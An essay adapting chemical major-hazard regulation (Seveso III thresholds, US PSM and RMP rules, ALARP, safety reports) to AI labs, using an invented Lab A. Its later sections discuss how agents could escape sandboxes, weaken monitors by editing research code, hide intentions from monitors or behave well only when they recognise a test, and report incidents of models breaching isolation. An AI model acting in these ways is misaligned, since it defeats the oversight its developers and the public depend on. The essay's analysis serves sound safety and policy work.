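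Part 1 of Annex I of the European Union's directive covers every substance in a listed hazard category, such as flammable gases. Part 2 names 48 substances or groups of substances. Most entries have two threshold quantities in tonnes, one for the lower tier and a larger one for the upper tier. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report.

| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
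|---|---|---|
| Most acutely toxic substances (category H1) | 5 | 20 |
| Other acutely toxic substances (category H2) | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases (category P2) | 10 | 50 |
| Chlorine (named) | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen (named) | 5 | 50 |
| Liquefied flammable gases and natural gas (named) | 50 | 200 |

A substance listed by name has its own thresholds, which replace those of its category. Hydrogen is a flammable gas, but its threshold is half the general one for flammable gases, while the threshold for liquefied petroleum gas is five times the general one. Six of the named entries have only one threshold, and a site that reaches it goes straight into the upper tier. That threshold is 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal, and one kilogram for dioxins.

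The threshold can also depend on how the operator keeps the substance. For most flammable liquids the lower-tier threshold is 5,000 tonnes, but it drops to 10 tonnes if the operator keeps the liquid above its boiling point, because a leak would quickly turn to vapour.

About 43% of the sites that the directive covered in 2022 were in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Power generation and supply accounted for 15% of the sites, fuel storage for 11%, and wholesale and retail for 9%. Many operators therefore hold dangerous substances without making any.

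### Adding up fractions

An operator could keep ten toxic substances on one site, each a little below its threshold. Annex I deals with this through a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its threshold (Q) and adds the results. The site falls under the directive if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of another toxic substance in category H2, which has a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes. The sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1. Because this exceeds 1, the site belongs to the lower tier even though neither substance reaches its own threshold. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200, or about 0.37, so the operator does not have to write a safety report.

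The operator makes this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and does not add the three sums together. Suppose a site held 30 tonnes of a substance that was toxic but not flammable and 25 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, each with a threshold of 50 tonnes. The health sum would be 0.6 and the physical sum 0.5, so the site would stay outside the directive. Many substances have several hazards, and these count in each group that applies to them.

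An operator may leave a substance out of the count if the site holds no more than 2% of the threshold (200 kilograms for chlorine at the lower tier) and keeps it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. The second condition prevents an operator from ignoring a small cylinder beside a large fuel tank.

### What counts as present

Coverage depends on the largest amount of a substance present or likely to be present at any one time. A tank that is half empty on inspection day counts at the highest level the operator expects it to reach. The European Union's definition of "presence" also includes substances the operator expects to arrive, and a new site must notify the authority before it starts operating.

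Substances that could foreseeably form during a loss of control also count toward the thresholds. The operator of a plant like the one near Seveso would have to work out how much dioxin a runaway reaction could produce and compare that amount with the one-kilogram threshold.

Annex I also has rules for missing information. If a substance has no official classification but could cause a comparable accident, the operator must provisionally assign it to the most similar entry. If nobody knows how much explosive an article contains, the whole article counts as explosive. In both cases uncertainty brings more material under the directive. The Commission can propose removing a substance if it finds that the substance is physically incapable of causing a major accident, but removal requires evidence and new legislation.

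### The American lists and the laboratory exemption

American thresholds are often lower than European ones, but the counting rules are simpler. Appendix A of the PSM rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives each listed chemical one threshold in pounds. The threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, or about 680 kilograms, roughly a fifteenth of the European figure. Employers compare the quantity of each chemical with its own threshold and do not add up fractions for different chemicals.

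PSM counts chemicals by process, whereas Seveso III counts them by site. A process includes any group of connected vessels, as well as separate vessels close enough for one release to involve them all. OSHA applied this definition to an employer with twelve tanks, each holding 1,200 pounds of chlorine. Each tank was below the threshold and the employer pumped from only one at a time, but OSHA counted all 14,400 pounds because pipes connected the tanks. Two such tanks in distant, unconnected buildings would have been separate processes, and the rule would have covered neither.

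RMP's laboratory exemption lets an operator leave out of its threshold calculation any substance that it makes, processes or uses in a laboratory under the supervision of a technically qualified individual, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Threshold determination*. The exemption does not cover specialty chemical production, pilot-plant work or activities outside the laboratory. It also does not cover chemicals stored elsewhere on the site, even if they will later go into the laboratory, according to the EPA's *If laboratory chemicals are stored outside the laboratory, are they exempt*.

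The EU AI Act's research exemption depends heavily on the purpose of the work, which a company can describe to suit itself. An exemption modelled on RMP would depend on scale, place and supervision, which an inspector can observe. A researcher examining one copy of a model on an isolated machine would probably qualify. Lab A would struggle to claim the exemption for 12,000 agents that can change its research code, because nobody can supervise them as closely as a chemist supervises work at a lab bench. A drafter would still have to decide how many agents one qualified person may supervise, and there is no figure in chemical law to copy.

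### How lists have failed

In September 2001 several hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser ingredient, exploded in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser works in Toulouse, killing about 30 people. The accident exposed a gap in the Seveso list. The rules already covered the works, but the warehouse held rejected material, and the annex then had separate thresholds only for normal technical and fertiliser grades. An amendment in 2003 revised the entries. Annex I now lists ammonium nitrate four times, with lower-tier thresholds that range from 5,000 tonnes for some compound fertilisers down to 10 tonnes for rejected or returned material, the same as for most explosives.

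An AI list could easily repeat this mistake by describing only finished models. In some ways, the "helpful-only" versions that some researchers use are like reject fertiliser, as are snapshots that a developer saves during training and then abandons. A drafter who learned from Toulouse would list both separately from the model that customers receive and give them a lower threshold.

The chemical that exploded at West, Texas, was not on the RMP list at all. On 17 April 2013 a fire and explosion at a fertiliser company there killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate. The Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* explains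 that RMP covered the company's tanks of anhydrous ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate. The same article quotes a fertiliser retailers' association, which observed that the ammonia tanks had withstood the blast. The association was arguing against stricter rules for fertiliser shops, which it said would cost the industry more than $100 million. But its observation also supports stricter rules, since the tanks that withstood the blast were the ones RMP covered.

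American regulators had opportunities to close the gap. OSHA inadvertently left ammonium nitrate off the PSM list in 1992, although its reactivity would have qualified it, according to Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives*. But the CSB's *West Preliminary Findings* show that OSHA considered adding the chemical in the late 1990s and shelved the proposal in 2001. In 2002 the CSB published a study of 167 earlier accidents with reactive chemicals.

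Reform after the explosion was also slow. The CSB asked the EPA to put fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate under RMP, and asked OSHA either to put it under PSM or to revise its standard for explosives (CSB, *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*). The EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and planned no immediate action (CSB, *Status Change Summary*). In February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, the EPA told the board that it intended to evaluate the idea in a future action (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2023).

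AI would be much harder to regulate with a list of this kind. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, rose steeply within six months. Hazard categories and a rule for provisional classification would handle such rapid change better than a list of named systems, because they would cover new systems without a new rulemaking.

Any threshold also leaves out the sites just below it. *Assessing the Major Industrial Accident Potential Based on Dangerous Substance Criteria* (Castro Rodriguez, Shi et al., 2025) points out that plants outside Seveso III can have accidents that meet the directive's own criteria for a major accident. Governments must report an accident to the Commission if it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity, which is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine. A site with 8 tonnes of chlorine and no other dangerous substances is below the lower-tier threshold,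 but it could release more than six times the reportable amount.

A lower threshold would cover that site, along with many others that pose little danger. Regulators set thresholds to decide where inspectors should spend their time, and a site below them isn't necessarily safe. The same would be true of thresholds for AI labs.

### Quantities for an AI list

Five measures are plausible candidates for an AI inventory. None was designed to measure danger.

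| Candidate | What an inspector could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Records of chips and running time | Leaves out everything done with the model after training |
| Compute spent running models | Usage records from the computing cluster | Operations become more productive as methods improve |
| Number of agents at work | Logs of active sessions | The developer decides what counts as one agent |
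| Access granted | Permission settings and credentials | Has no natural unit |
| Measured capability | Test results | Tests go out of date, and developers may dispute what they show |

The number of agents is the easiest of the five to manipulate. A lab could reduce its total by nine by replacing ten short-lived agents with one that did the same work ten times as fast. Compute used to run models is harder to disguise because it requires chips, which use electricity and appear in the accounts. But a better algorithm can do the same work with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually become more lenient.

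Access is the measure most closely connected with harm. An agent that can only read a document is much less dangerous than one that can rewrite the company's training code, even if both run on the same model. Annex I already treats flammable liquids in a similar way. Its threshold is 500 times lower for a liquid kept above its boiling point, because the same liquid is far more dangerous in that state.

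Capability tests come closest to measuring the hazard itself, but they are hard to keep meaningful. Models took only fifteen months to reach the top of the scale on CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published results. A legal category based on such a test would soon have contained every leading model and stopped distinguishing the most dangerous from the rest.

### Lab A's inventory

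The Seveso arithmetic is easy to apply to a hypothetical Lab A, using invented figures and thresholds. Suppose a law sets lower-tier thresholds of 10^26 operations for training, 20,000 agents with write access to research code, and 10^25 operations a month used to run AI on AI research.

| Item | Lab A holds | Invented threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its largest model | 3×10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 0.3 |
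| Agents with write access | 12,000 | 20,000 | 0.6 |
| Monthly compute for AI research | 3×10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

Lab A is below each of the three thresholds, but its ratios add up to more than 1, so it would have to notify the authority. If the upper-tier thresholds were five times as high, as they are for several Annex I entries, its upper-tier total would be 0.24, and it would need a prevention policy but not a safety report. The agent threshold is close to the number of agents already in use. If the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform all had write access, the ratio for agents alone would be 1.5.

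Lab A's total of 1.2 is less informative than the chemical site's 1.1. The site's six tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of another toxic substance can both poison people, and the health sum counts each tonne once. Lab A's agents and its monthly compute are largely two measurements of the same activity, because Lab A uses much of the compute to run the agents. If the law left out the monthly compute, the total would be 0.9, and if it left out the agents instead, the total would be 0.6. Either way, the law would no longer cover Lab A, although nothing at the company had changed.

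Addition also assumes that each item is dangerous by itself. That is roughly true of toxic gases, since a chlorine leak is harmful whatever else is stored nearby. The danger from AI agents depends on a combination of factors. Thousands of capable agents with no access to anything important may do little damage, and so may a weak model with access to everything. If the danger came from capability, numbers and access together, multiplying them would be more accurate than adding them, but nobody has the data to weight each factor.

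A better way to borrow from Annex I would be to assign a category first and then apply that category's quantity threshold. Chemists determine how toxic a substance is, which gives its category, and the category sets the threshold in tonnes. For AI, capability and access would set the category, and the quantity would be the number of agents or the compute spent running them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the threshold were 5,000 agents for a model that can do research for days without help and can change training code, and 50,000 for a weaker model with the same access. Lab A's 12,000 agents would be 2.4 times the threshold if its model were in the first category and 0.24 times the threshold if it were in the second.

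Coverage would then depend on a model's category, which would give developers an incentive to misclassify their models. Following the rule for explosives of unknown quantity, an untested model could go into the most dangerous category until its developer showed that it belonged elsewhere. This default would give developers a reason to test their models. It would also be expensive for small developers, so the law might apply it only to those above a spending threshold.

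### Whether compute is too poor a measure

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case against compute thresholds. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. No research finding linked the 10^26 figure to catastrophic risk. Most of the bill's supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

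In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though its training compute was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. The threshold was therefore already missing relevant models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models and distract regulators from the dangerous ones.

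They add that training compute is hard to define. Developers use models to generate artificial training data, and it is unclear whether that computation should count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some computation is repeated. If models eventually learn continuously while in use, all their computation might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could exploit the answers to keep a model just below the threshold.

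Tonnes are an imperfect measure as well. Five tonnes of chlorine in a corroded tank are more dangerous than nine tonnes in a sound one, and the law puts neither site in the lower tier unless other dangerous substances are present. Chemical law also needs detailed counting rules, and Annex I has more than 20 notes on matters as specific as how to classify liquids that have passed a particular combustion test. A drafter could write similar notes about failed training runs. The o1 example is mainly an argument against counting only training compute, and a law can also count the compute used to run models.

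A site rule makes one of the hardest questions for laws about individual models easier to answer. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. A law about individual models has to specify whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was. A law about sites has much less need to, because both models are on the same site and the operator must control the hazards of everything there.

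The objection that developers will game compute thresholds is harder to answer. In guidance published in the Code of Federal Regulations, OSHA suggests that small employers cut their stocks of dangerous chemicals below the threshold, such as by ordering smaller shipments. A chemical company that does this avoids the rule but also makes its site safer, because less chlorine means a smaller release. An AI developer that trains a smaller model and then uses more compute to run it may avoid the rule without reducing the danger. Compute thresholds are acceptable for deciding who must notify regulators, where a mistake has minor consequences, but they are a weak basis for deciding who must prove that a system is safe.

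### Whether there is anything to count

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that regulators can verify AI development at all. Nuclear inspectors can visit facilities and inventory materials, but AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds and send abroad. Outsiders can't see them running, and training a model on rented computers looks the same as running a weather forecast. Koonin also notes that bank supervision works because banks need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab that disliked its supervisor could move, spread out its work or publish its models.

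This is a strong argument against relying on inspections to stop a hostile government or a secretive group from building a powerful model. It is weaker against a domestic site rule, because chemical regulators learn of most sites from the operators themselves. Regulators can then check the delivery records and the tanks. Koonin accepts a similar approach for AI, recommending that labs operating in the United States keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and make them available to a designated government body. He adds that such requirements can degenerate into "compliance theater" and would not restrain developers in other countries.

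His point about copying is a greater problem for the inventory than for the inspector. If ten tonnes of chlorine arrive at a site and seven leave or react, three should remain, and a discrepancy suggests a leak or a theft. But if somebody copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, the original stays in place and the inventory still balances. A site rule would therefore have to rely on access logs and security controls to detect the theft of a model.

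Running a model on a large scale, unlike copying it, takes physical resources. Lab A can make a million copies of its model, but it can't run a million agents without enough chips. An inspector could compare the number of agents Lab A declared with its computing capacity. This would give only an upper limit on the number of agents, because the chips may also be doing unrelated work, but it would show whether a declaration was implausibly low.

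### What an AI site would be

A model may have no single location, so applying Seveso III's definition of a site literally would produce odd results. A lab with agents in three buildings would have three sites, even if all the agents worked on the same code.

The PSM definition of a process is a better starting point because it depends on connection as well as distance. Under a version adapted to AI, two groups of machines might count as one site if an agent in one could change code, obtain passwords or start work in the other. Permissions would connect Lab A's computers in the way that pipes connected OSHA's twelve chlorine tanks.

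Suppose Lab A split its agents and monthly compute equally between two data centres, with 6,000 agents in each. If both groups of agents could still change the same code, the two centres would count as one site under the law, with a total of 1.2. If the groups had separate code and credentials, each site would count 0.3 for the model, 0.3 for the agents and 0.15 for the monthly compute. Each site's total would be 0.75, and Lab A would no longer be covered.

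OSHA's guidance approves of separation in chemical plants, provided that a release in one place will not cause a release in another. Separation improves safety less for AI, because copies of a model have the same faults, while two tanks usually fail for different reasons. If Lab A's model had learned to sabotage safety research, it would probably do so in both data centres. Regulators therefore have a reason to count all of one operator's copies of a listed model together, as Seveso III adds up the stocks across a whole establishment, and to use connections between machines only to decide which controls each group needs.

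When a lab rents its computing, regulators must also decide who the operator is. Seveso III defines the operator as anyone who operates or controls an establishment or installation, and national law may extend this to anyone with decisive power over the site's technical functioning. A company that rents out chemical tanks has to know what its customers keep in them, but cloud providers often don't know what their customers run, and many customers would object if they did. The AI developer is therefore the more natural operator, since it decides which models run and what they may access. The cloud provider could have a narrower duty, such as confirming how much capacity it has rented out.

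Two parts of Seveso III would help address risks that extend beyond a single site. The directive excludes transport between sites, which other laws cover, and an AI law could likewise leave transfers of model weights to security rules. It also requires authorities to identify neighbouring sites where an accident at one could cause or worsen an accident at the other, and requires the operators to exchange information. For AI labs, two sites would count as neighbours if one depended on the other's software or computers, however far apart they were.

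### Models still in training

The "anticipated" part of the definition of presence fits model training well, because a developer plans a large run long in advance, books the computers for it, and therefore knows roughly how many operations it will use. Under a Seveso-style rule, the developer would have to notify the authority before the run began, whereas California's SB 53 applies once training has started.

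The words about loss of control are harder to apply. Chemists can calculate how much dioxin a reaction could form, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate which abilities a training run will produce, even when they expect the model to improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to identify. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had not foreseen a particular ability. To be useful, the rule would have to depend on whether the developer could foresee a model in a more dangerous category, not on whether it could predict which dangerous ability would appear.

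The definition works better for quantities than for abilities. Suppose that some of Lab A's agents can start new computing jobs, including further copies of themselves, and that its computers have room for 30,000 agents (another invented figure). Lab A runs 12,000 today, a fraction of 0.6. If it lost control of the agents, their number could rise to 30,000 without anyone at the lab deciding to increase it, and the fraction would be 1.5. On the Seveso reading, the inventory would have to show the larger number. Lab A could lower that number by removing the agents' permission to start jobs, or by enforcing a limit on their number that the agents could not change.

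## Writing and judging the safety report

A chemical operator that crosses a threshold must write a notification and a prevention policy, and then, if it is in the upper tier, a safety report. AI developers have begun to write similar documents, mostly by choice, and some cover models that only employees use.

### Three documents and their deadlines

The notification is the shortest document. Besides the inventory and the activity on site, the European Union requires it to name the person in charge and describe anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator of a new site must send it "a reasonable period of time" before construction or operation starts. The operator must also tell the authority in advance about permanent closure and any significant increase or decrease in the quantity of dangerous substances.

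The major-accident prevention policy describes how an operator intends to run a dangerous site. Under EU rules, it must state the operator's aims, management's responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving, all in proportion to the hazard. Whether the operator has to submit it depends on national law. Upper-tier operators must carry out the policy through a formal safety management system, while lower-tier operators may use other suitable means. Both must review the policy at least every five years.

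The European Union requires the operator to demonstrate four things in its safety report: that it has identified its major-accident hazards and controls them, that its policy and management system are working, that it designed, built, runs and maintains the plant with adequate safety, and that it has an internal emergency plan. The report's fifth purpose is to help officials decide what else may be built nearby. The report must also name the organisations that helped to write it, so an inspector can see how much of it came from consultants.

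Annex II of the EU directive lists the minimum contents of a safety report. The right-hand column below adapts them to Lab A, and nobody has proposed this version as law.

| Part of Annex II | What a chemical operator writes | What Lab A might write |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Who is responsible for preventing accidents, and how | Who may give an agent a new permission |
| Surroundings | Location, weather, geology, neighbouring sites | Outside systems that the agents could reach |
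| Installation and substances | Processes, maximum quantities, behaviour in normal and accidental conditions | Models held, agents running, permissions, behaviour in tests and in real work |
| Accident scenarios | How each accident could happen, how bad it would be, what past accidents taught | An agent leaving its permitted environment, or damaging research code |
| Limiting the damage | Detectors, shut-off valves, water sprays, alarms | Monitors, a way to pause every agent, clean copies of the code |

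Annex II requires the probability of the scenarios "or the conditions under which they occur", so a chemical operator can satisfy the directive without giving a numerical probability. That option would matter a good deal to an AI lab.

The operator of a new upper-tier site must submit its safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation. The operator of an existing site that newly comes under the directive has two years to submit one. The authority must give its conclusions on the report before the operator starts, and it may prohibit the site from opening. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after any major accident, and whenever new facts or near misses justify it. Five years would cover several generations of AI models, so for a lab the rules on change would matter more than the five-year review.

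### How a British inspector judges a report

Taken literally, the COMAH duty to take "all measures necessary" has no limit, since an operator can always add another precaution. British authorities therefore judge compliance by an older test, whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a coal-mining case in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An employer may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

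Inspectors usually begin with good practice, asking whether the site has at least the protection that recognised codes and standards specify for that kind of tank or process. They expect detailed calculations when the codes do not settle the matter or when the hazard is unusually large. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a calculated risk of death above about one in 1,000 a year for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in ordinary circumstances, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. The ALARP test applies mainly to risks between those limits.

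Suppose an accident at a depot would kill ten people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and an extra shut-off valve would cut the chance to one in 10,000. The valve would save 0.009 lives a year on average, or 0.18 over 20 years. If the operator values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000. (All these figures are invented.) A price of £500,000 would be more than the benefit but not grossly more, so an inspector would probably expect the operator to fit the valve. The operator could reasonably refuse to fit it if it cost £20 million.

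An inspector who accepts this reasoning does not certify the site as safe, and the operator remains responsible.

An AI inspector would struggle with both steps. AI developers have few settled standards, so the inspector would have little good practice to compare a lab with and would have to turn to the developer's own calculations much sooner than a chemical inspector does. Those calculations would also rest on far weaker data.

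### Company policies and safety cases

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues distinguished a safety framework, a developer's plan for managing risk across all its systems, from a safety case, an argument that one system is safe enough. The Seveso Directive separates the prevention policy from the safety report in a similar way. In the safety case, the developer has to explain why following the framework is enough.

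OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* works as a prevention policy in some respects. It assigns responsibility: an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. For models at the "High" capability level, OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it also promised them during development, whether or not it planned to release the model, which comes close to a rule based on presence.

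Documents written for legal compliance can be narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the Californian and European laws, covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive disputes parts of Calvin's wider list of criticisms. Even so, a simple lower-tier duty to have a prevention policy for internal systems would add something to what these companies have put in writing for regulators.

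Buhl and colleagues proposed that a safety case have four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer has to start by assuming the system is unsafe, then argue that it is safe. In their example, the objective is that the system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers. The scope covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

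The argument from inability works only while models are weak. For more dangerous models, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases the same year, noting that a full one could run to hundreds of pages, with much more quantitative assessment, and that a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach.

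*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this line of work from the standpoint of safety engineering, mainly over timing. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas most AI safety cases consist of an argument, made at deployment, that tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and an uneventful test flight is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the earlier decisions might include which data to remove before training, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

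Seveso III supports the engineers on this point, because it requires operators to justify a plant's design and construction as well as its operation. The paper also finds gaps in the reasoning of existing AI templates. In one, test evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument for why those tests are sufficient.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

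Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is probably the closest thing to a safety report that an AI developer has published. It deals with internal use directly. Anthropic builds its argument about the danger that a model with unintended aims does serious harm from eight claims, two of which it divides into narrower ones.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that last judgment is wrong. A depot operator might similarly write that a tank is very unlikely to split and that the wall around it is somewhat likely to hold the contents, but an inspector would want to know much more about the wall.

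Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" judgment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. From each line alone, Anthropic concludes "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined judgment is stronger than any of these, which is reasonable if the four lines could not all be wrong for the same reason. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behaved well only when they recognised a test, both the current tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models could be misleading.

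The report describes a review before internal deployment, roughly when a Seveso authority would give its conclusions. It also details monitoring, sandboxes (isolated computing environments meant to contain whatever runs in them), code review and the security of model weights. Anthropic organises the document by threat, so it does not read like a site inventory. The company published its count of agents separately the following month.

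Outside scrutiny was limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

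The same report also shows that a safeguard can exist on paper but not in practice. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lapse, and San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* gives the dates. From May 2025 to April 2026, some conversations between Anthropic's models and about 50,000 contractors hired to rate them bypassed the filters that detect dangerous biological requests. When Anthropic rechecked the 133 million exchanges, it found 1,197 conversations that might be a concern, or about one for every 110,000 exchanges. It reported no clear case of anyone gaining significant help towards a weapon. But Anthropic had believed the filters were on, and it raised its risk assessment above the one it published in February.

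Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since no inspector would have found it. The episode still casts doubt on the February verdict, which the company reached while the filters were off. A chemical operator can make the same mistake with a gas detector, but it has to expect someone to test it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI went further than Buhl and colleagues on when developers should need a safety case. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

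The accompanying guidelines are mostly about safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend:

- checking training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating, and penalising models that cheat
- tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress
- attacking the sandboxes with the newest models in order to find weaknesses
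- keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can alter afterwards
- monitoring agents live, with an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. This is odd for a site rule, like a safety report that covers the reactor but leaves out the storage tanks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly fills the gap. OpenAI now describes safety cases as a process it has introduced, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It also monitors every internal deployment where a model uses tools. The review is internal, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight.

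An ALARP inspector could use the September guidelines. If other labs adopted them, the guidelines would begin to count as recognised good practice, and a lab that kept alterable records would then have to explain why.

| What a Seveso safety report requires | Buhl and colleagues' proposal | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification before operation | Mainly before release | Describes a review before internal use | Before a training run continues |
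| Accident scenarios with their likelihood or conditions | A numerical limit in the sample case | Claims about misalignment, graded in words | No settled format yet |
| Measures to prevent and limit accidents | Safeguards form part of the scope | Monitoring, sandboxes, code review | Sandboxes, monitoring, automatic pauses |
| An authority that can refuse | Suggested as one option | None | None |

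### An agent leaves its permitted environment

Under the invented thresholds used so far, Lab A is in the lower tier and would not have to write a safety report. If the law placed its model in a more dangerous category, Lab A would have to write one. An obvious scenario to include would be an agent trying to use a computer outside the environment where Lab A allows it to work.

Lab A has two safeguards. The sandbox should block the attempt. If it doesn't, a monitor should notice what the agent is doing and pause it before it does any harm. An accident happens only if both fail. Suppose that agents make ten such attempts a year and that each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, the calculation is

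10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 accidents a year

or one every ten years.

Safeguards often fail together. One power cut can disable a pump and its alarm, and one badly trained technician can service both. Reliability engineers allow for this by estimating what share of each safeguard's failures also disables the other. They call this share beta (β). If p is the chance that a safeguard fails and f is the number of attempts a year, then

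accidents per year = f × [βp + ((1 − β)p)²]

The term βp is the chance of a shared failure. The remaining failures are independent, so the formula multiplies their probabilities, (1 − β)p for each safeguard. If a fifth of the failures are shared, the shared part is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the independent part is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, for a total of 0.0264. Ten attempts a year then lead to about 0.26 accidents, or one every four years, even though each safeguard still fails one time in ten.

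| Share of failures in common (β) | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| All | 1.00 |

If a fifth of failures disable every safeguard, adding a third safeguard of the same quality only reduces accidents from 0.26 to about 0.21, whereas it would reduce them tenfold if the safeguards failed independently. Lab A would do better to keep two safeguards and halve the proportion of shared failures, which would reduce the figure to 0.18. An inspector reviewing a long list of safeguards should therefore ask what could defeat all of them at once.

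The formula also shows how demanding the 2024 sample objective is. If Lab A has 0.26 accidents a year, it can meet a limit of one in ten million a year for a catastrophe only if fewer than one in 2.6 million of these accidents would kill 1,000 people. No test could establish that directly, so Lab A would need an argument about what the agents can do once they are out.

### When AI models watch AI models

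Real incidents give some idea of how the two safeguards behave. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a training run in September 2026 in which a model used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The isolation failed, but the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though the attack prompted OpenAI to build the expanded system, so the system should do well on it.

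A sandbox and a monitor work in different ways, but independence is harder to show between monitors that are themselves AI models. OpenAI's system starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full record. If a lab's reviewers see only what its probes have flagged, they will also miss anything the probes miss. If the reviewers depend on the agent's written reasoning, an agent that leaves out its intentions will be harder for all of them to catch.

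A reviewer model may also have the same blind spots as the model it reviews, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Anthropic's Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could well find real errors but is a weak independent check on Claude.

Lab A's 12,000 agents can also change its research code. If the monitoring software is part of that code, an agent could weaken the monitor before it tries to escape the sandbox. Chemical engineers don't have this problem, because chlorine leaks are not deliberately timed for when the detector is off. The ten attempts a year may not be independent, because all the agents run on the same model and a method that works for one will probably work for the rest.

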